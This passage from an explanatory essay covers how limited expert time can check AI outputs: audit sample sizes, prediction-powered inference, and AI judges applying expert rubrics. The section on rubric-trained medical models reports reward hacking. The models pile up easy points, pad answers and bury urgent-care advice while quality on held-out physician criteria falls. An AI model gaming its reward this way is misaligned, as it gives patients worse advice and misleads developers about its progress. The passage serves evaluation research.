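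| 10% | 30 | 2.5 hours | 360 hours | 2.4 |
| 5% | 60 | 5 hours | 720 hours | 4.8 |
| 1% | 300 | 25 hours | 3,600 hours | 24 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 250 hours | 36,000 hours | 240 |

If the thirty specialists divided 300 short answers among themselves, each could finish auditing in less than an hour. Auditing 300 research proofs would take them almost six months. Finding one error among the 300 would raise the upper bound on the error rate to about 1.6%.

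Experts need much less time to discover that a system is unreliable than to confirm that it is reliable. About one in seven of the olympiad proofs that passed Grayzel's panel of three AI judges was wrong. If experts check 20 of those proofs at random, they have a better than 95% chance of finding at least one error. A developer could therefore start with a small audit and pay for a large one only if the system passes.

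The number of outputs an audit has to check depends very little on the size of the batch, so audits save the most time on large batches. About 216 of the results in OpenAI's October release had no complete Lean certificate. Checking 60 of them at random and finding no errors would put the error rate below about 5%, and would take 720 hours, compared with about 2,600 to check them all. But around ten of the 216 could still be wrong, and nobody would know which ones. That may be acceptable to a developer who wants to use the proofs as training data, but not to a mathematician who wants to build on one of them.

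The sample also has to be random. If auditors skip the longest proofs because each takes weeks to read, the bound applies only to the shorter ones. Experts miss some errors, and if they catch four in five of the wrong proofs, an error-free sample of 300 gives a bound of 1.25% instead of 1%. An audit can't reveal mistakes that every expert in the field would make.

Leike suggests a way to create test cases for judges without first assessing the original work. Someone deliberately adds a flaw to an output of unknown quality, which almost certainly makes it worse. A good judge, human or AI, should then prefer the original. However, realistic flaws are hard to create.

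### Making 300 labels worth 500

An AI judge can grade every output, but its grades may be biased. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that uses a few expert labels to correct this bias. It takes the average of the AI judge's grades over all N outputs and adds the average difference between the experts' verdicts and the judge's on the n outputs that both have graded:

estimate = average of AI grades over N + average of (expert − AI) over n

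Suppose an AI judge passes 72% of 10,000 proofs. Experts grade a random 300 and pass eight percentage points fewer than the judge on the same 300. The estimated share of good proofs is then 72% − 8% = 64%. Even a judge that passes far too many proofs doesn't bias the estimate, because the experts' grades measure the excess.

The method also makes the estimate more precise. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, and experts would pass half the proofs, then every verdict is 0.5 away from the average, so the variance of a single verdict is 0.5² = 0.25. If experts grade n proofs without an AI judge, the variance of their average verdict is 0.25/n.

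Now suppose an AI judge agrees with the experts 85% of the time and is too generous as often as it is too strict. The difference between the expert's verdict and the judge's is 0 for 85% of the proofs, +1 for 7.5% and −1 for the other 7.5%. Its average is zero and its variance is

0.075 × 1² + 0.075 × (−1)² = 0.15

The variance of the corrected estimate is therefore about 0.15/n, because the average of the AI grades adds very little when N is large. Experts working alone would need n′ labels to be equally precise, where

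0.25/n′ = 0.15/300, so n′ = 500

The 300 labels give the precision that would ordinarily require 500, so the margin of error falls from 5.7 percentage points to 4.4. Collecting another 200 labels for research proofs would have taken 2,400 hours, or 16 weeks of the thirty specialists' time.

A judge that is right on 85% of the proofs still leaves 60% of the original variance. When the judge and the expert disagree, their verdicts differ by a full point, while a verdict is never more than half a point from the average. Variance uses squared differences, so each disagreement counts four times as much, and four times 15% is 60%.

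| AI judge's agreement with experts | What 300 expert labels are worth |
|---|---|
| 75% | 300 |
| 85% | 500 |
| 90% | 750 |
| 95% | 1,500 |

Giving the judge's grades less than full weight does a little better. At 85% agreement the best weight is 0.7, which makes the estimate from the 300 expert labels about as precise as one from 590 expert labels alone.

AI judges often agree with experts much less than that on difficult work. The automated grader in *GDPval* agreed with professionals about 66% of the time. At that rate, if we ignore ties, the simple method would make 300 labels worth only about 220, and even the best weight would make them worth only about 330.

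Prediction-powered inference is also a poor way to show that errors are rare. If only 5% of the outputs are bad, the variance of the experts' verdicts is just 0.0475, so a judge that disagrees with them on 15% of the outputs would make the estimate less precise if given full weight. Like an audit, the method estimates only an average.

### One expert's rubric, thousands of grades

A developer can reward particular answers by having an expert write a rubric and an AI judge apply it. Suppose a specialist takes five hours to write 25 criteria for a problem and would need 25 minutes to score each attempt by hand. Scoring 1,000 attempts would take about 417 hours. With an AI judge, the specialist would work only the five hours it takes to write the criteria.

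This saves time on repeated attempts at one problem, but a new problem usually needs a new rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on 12,519 medical prompts, each with its own rubric. At five hours per rubric, the thirty specialists would need eight years to write that many. Developers therefore often let models write the rubrics, but these contain no expert judgment unless an expert checks them.

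AI judges can apply some expert rubrics about as consistently as experts do. In *PRBench* (2025), experts and AI judges decided whether answers to 101 professional tasks met each criterion. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between two experts was 0.81, and agreement between experts and the better AI judges was 0.80. But in *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which covers long research reports, AI judges scored only 0.72 to 0.76, at least 0.12 below the best agreement between people.

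Those figures show that a machine can apply criteria much as a person does, but the criteria might leave out what experts care about. *ResearchQA* (2025) tested this more directly by having experts choose the better of two answers to a scholarly question. AI judges matched the experts' choices more often when they combined their own comparison with a rubric, and the best type of rubric helped in seven of eight fields. An open-weight judge with rubrics matched the experts about as well as Claude 4 Sonnet did without rubrics.

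Developers can't replace the experts in such a test with more AI judges. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that after rubrics were clarified without human labels, AI judges agreed more with one another but no more with people than before.

### Answers that collect points

Rubrics are less reliable for training than for grading, because the model learns to earn points in ways the writer didn't foresee. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a small model trained on medical rubrics. Its score on HealthBench criteria written for each conversation rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on and the researchers kept out of training. An AI judge scored the answers on both sets, but judges from two model families also preferred the untrained model's answers when they saw no rubric.

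The trained model's reply to the prompt "My baby has a fever" shows what went wrong. It was about 10,900 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the answer should not bury the advice to seek care in a mass of text.

This happened largely because the reward added up points. Suppose a rubric has 30 criteria worth one point each, and one of them is to tell the patient to call an ambulance. An answer that does this and meets ten other criteria earns 11 points. An answer that leaves out the ambulance but meets 20 easier criteria, such as reminding the patient to drink water, earns 20.

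Before training the model, the researchers found this incentive by editing its answers to 300 medical cases. Mentioning a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A developer could run the same check on an expert's rubric in a few hours and then ask the expert to fix it.

To fix this, the researchers grouped related criteria and awarded points only when an answer met every criterion in the group and avoided a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. Without lowering the other score, this raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, which was still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

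A weak AI judge makes the problem worse. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked its decisions with three stronger models. In the medical training, all three rejected 39% of the model's newly earned credit early on and 65% later. With a stronger judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%. A common mistake by GPT-4o-mini was to give credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part.

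Even with the stronger judge, the rubrics left things out. AI judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while those without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) similarly found in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* that some aspects of quality got worse as the total score rose, because training favoured the aspects with the most criteria.

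A developer who looked only at the training rubric would have seen steady progress in all these cases. In the medical example, the decline showed up on criteria that physicians had written and that were not used in training. Experts therefore have to spend some of their time writing criteria or giving direct verdicts that the developer keeps out of training, and producing new ones once the developer has used the old ones to choose between models.
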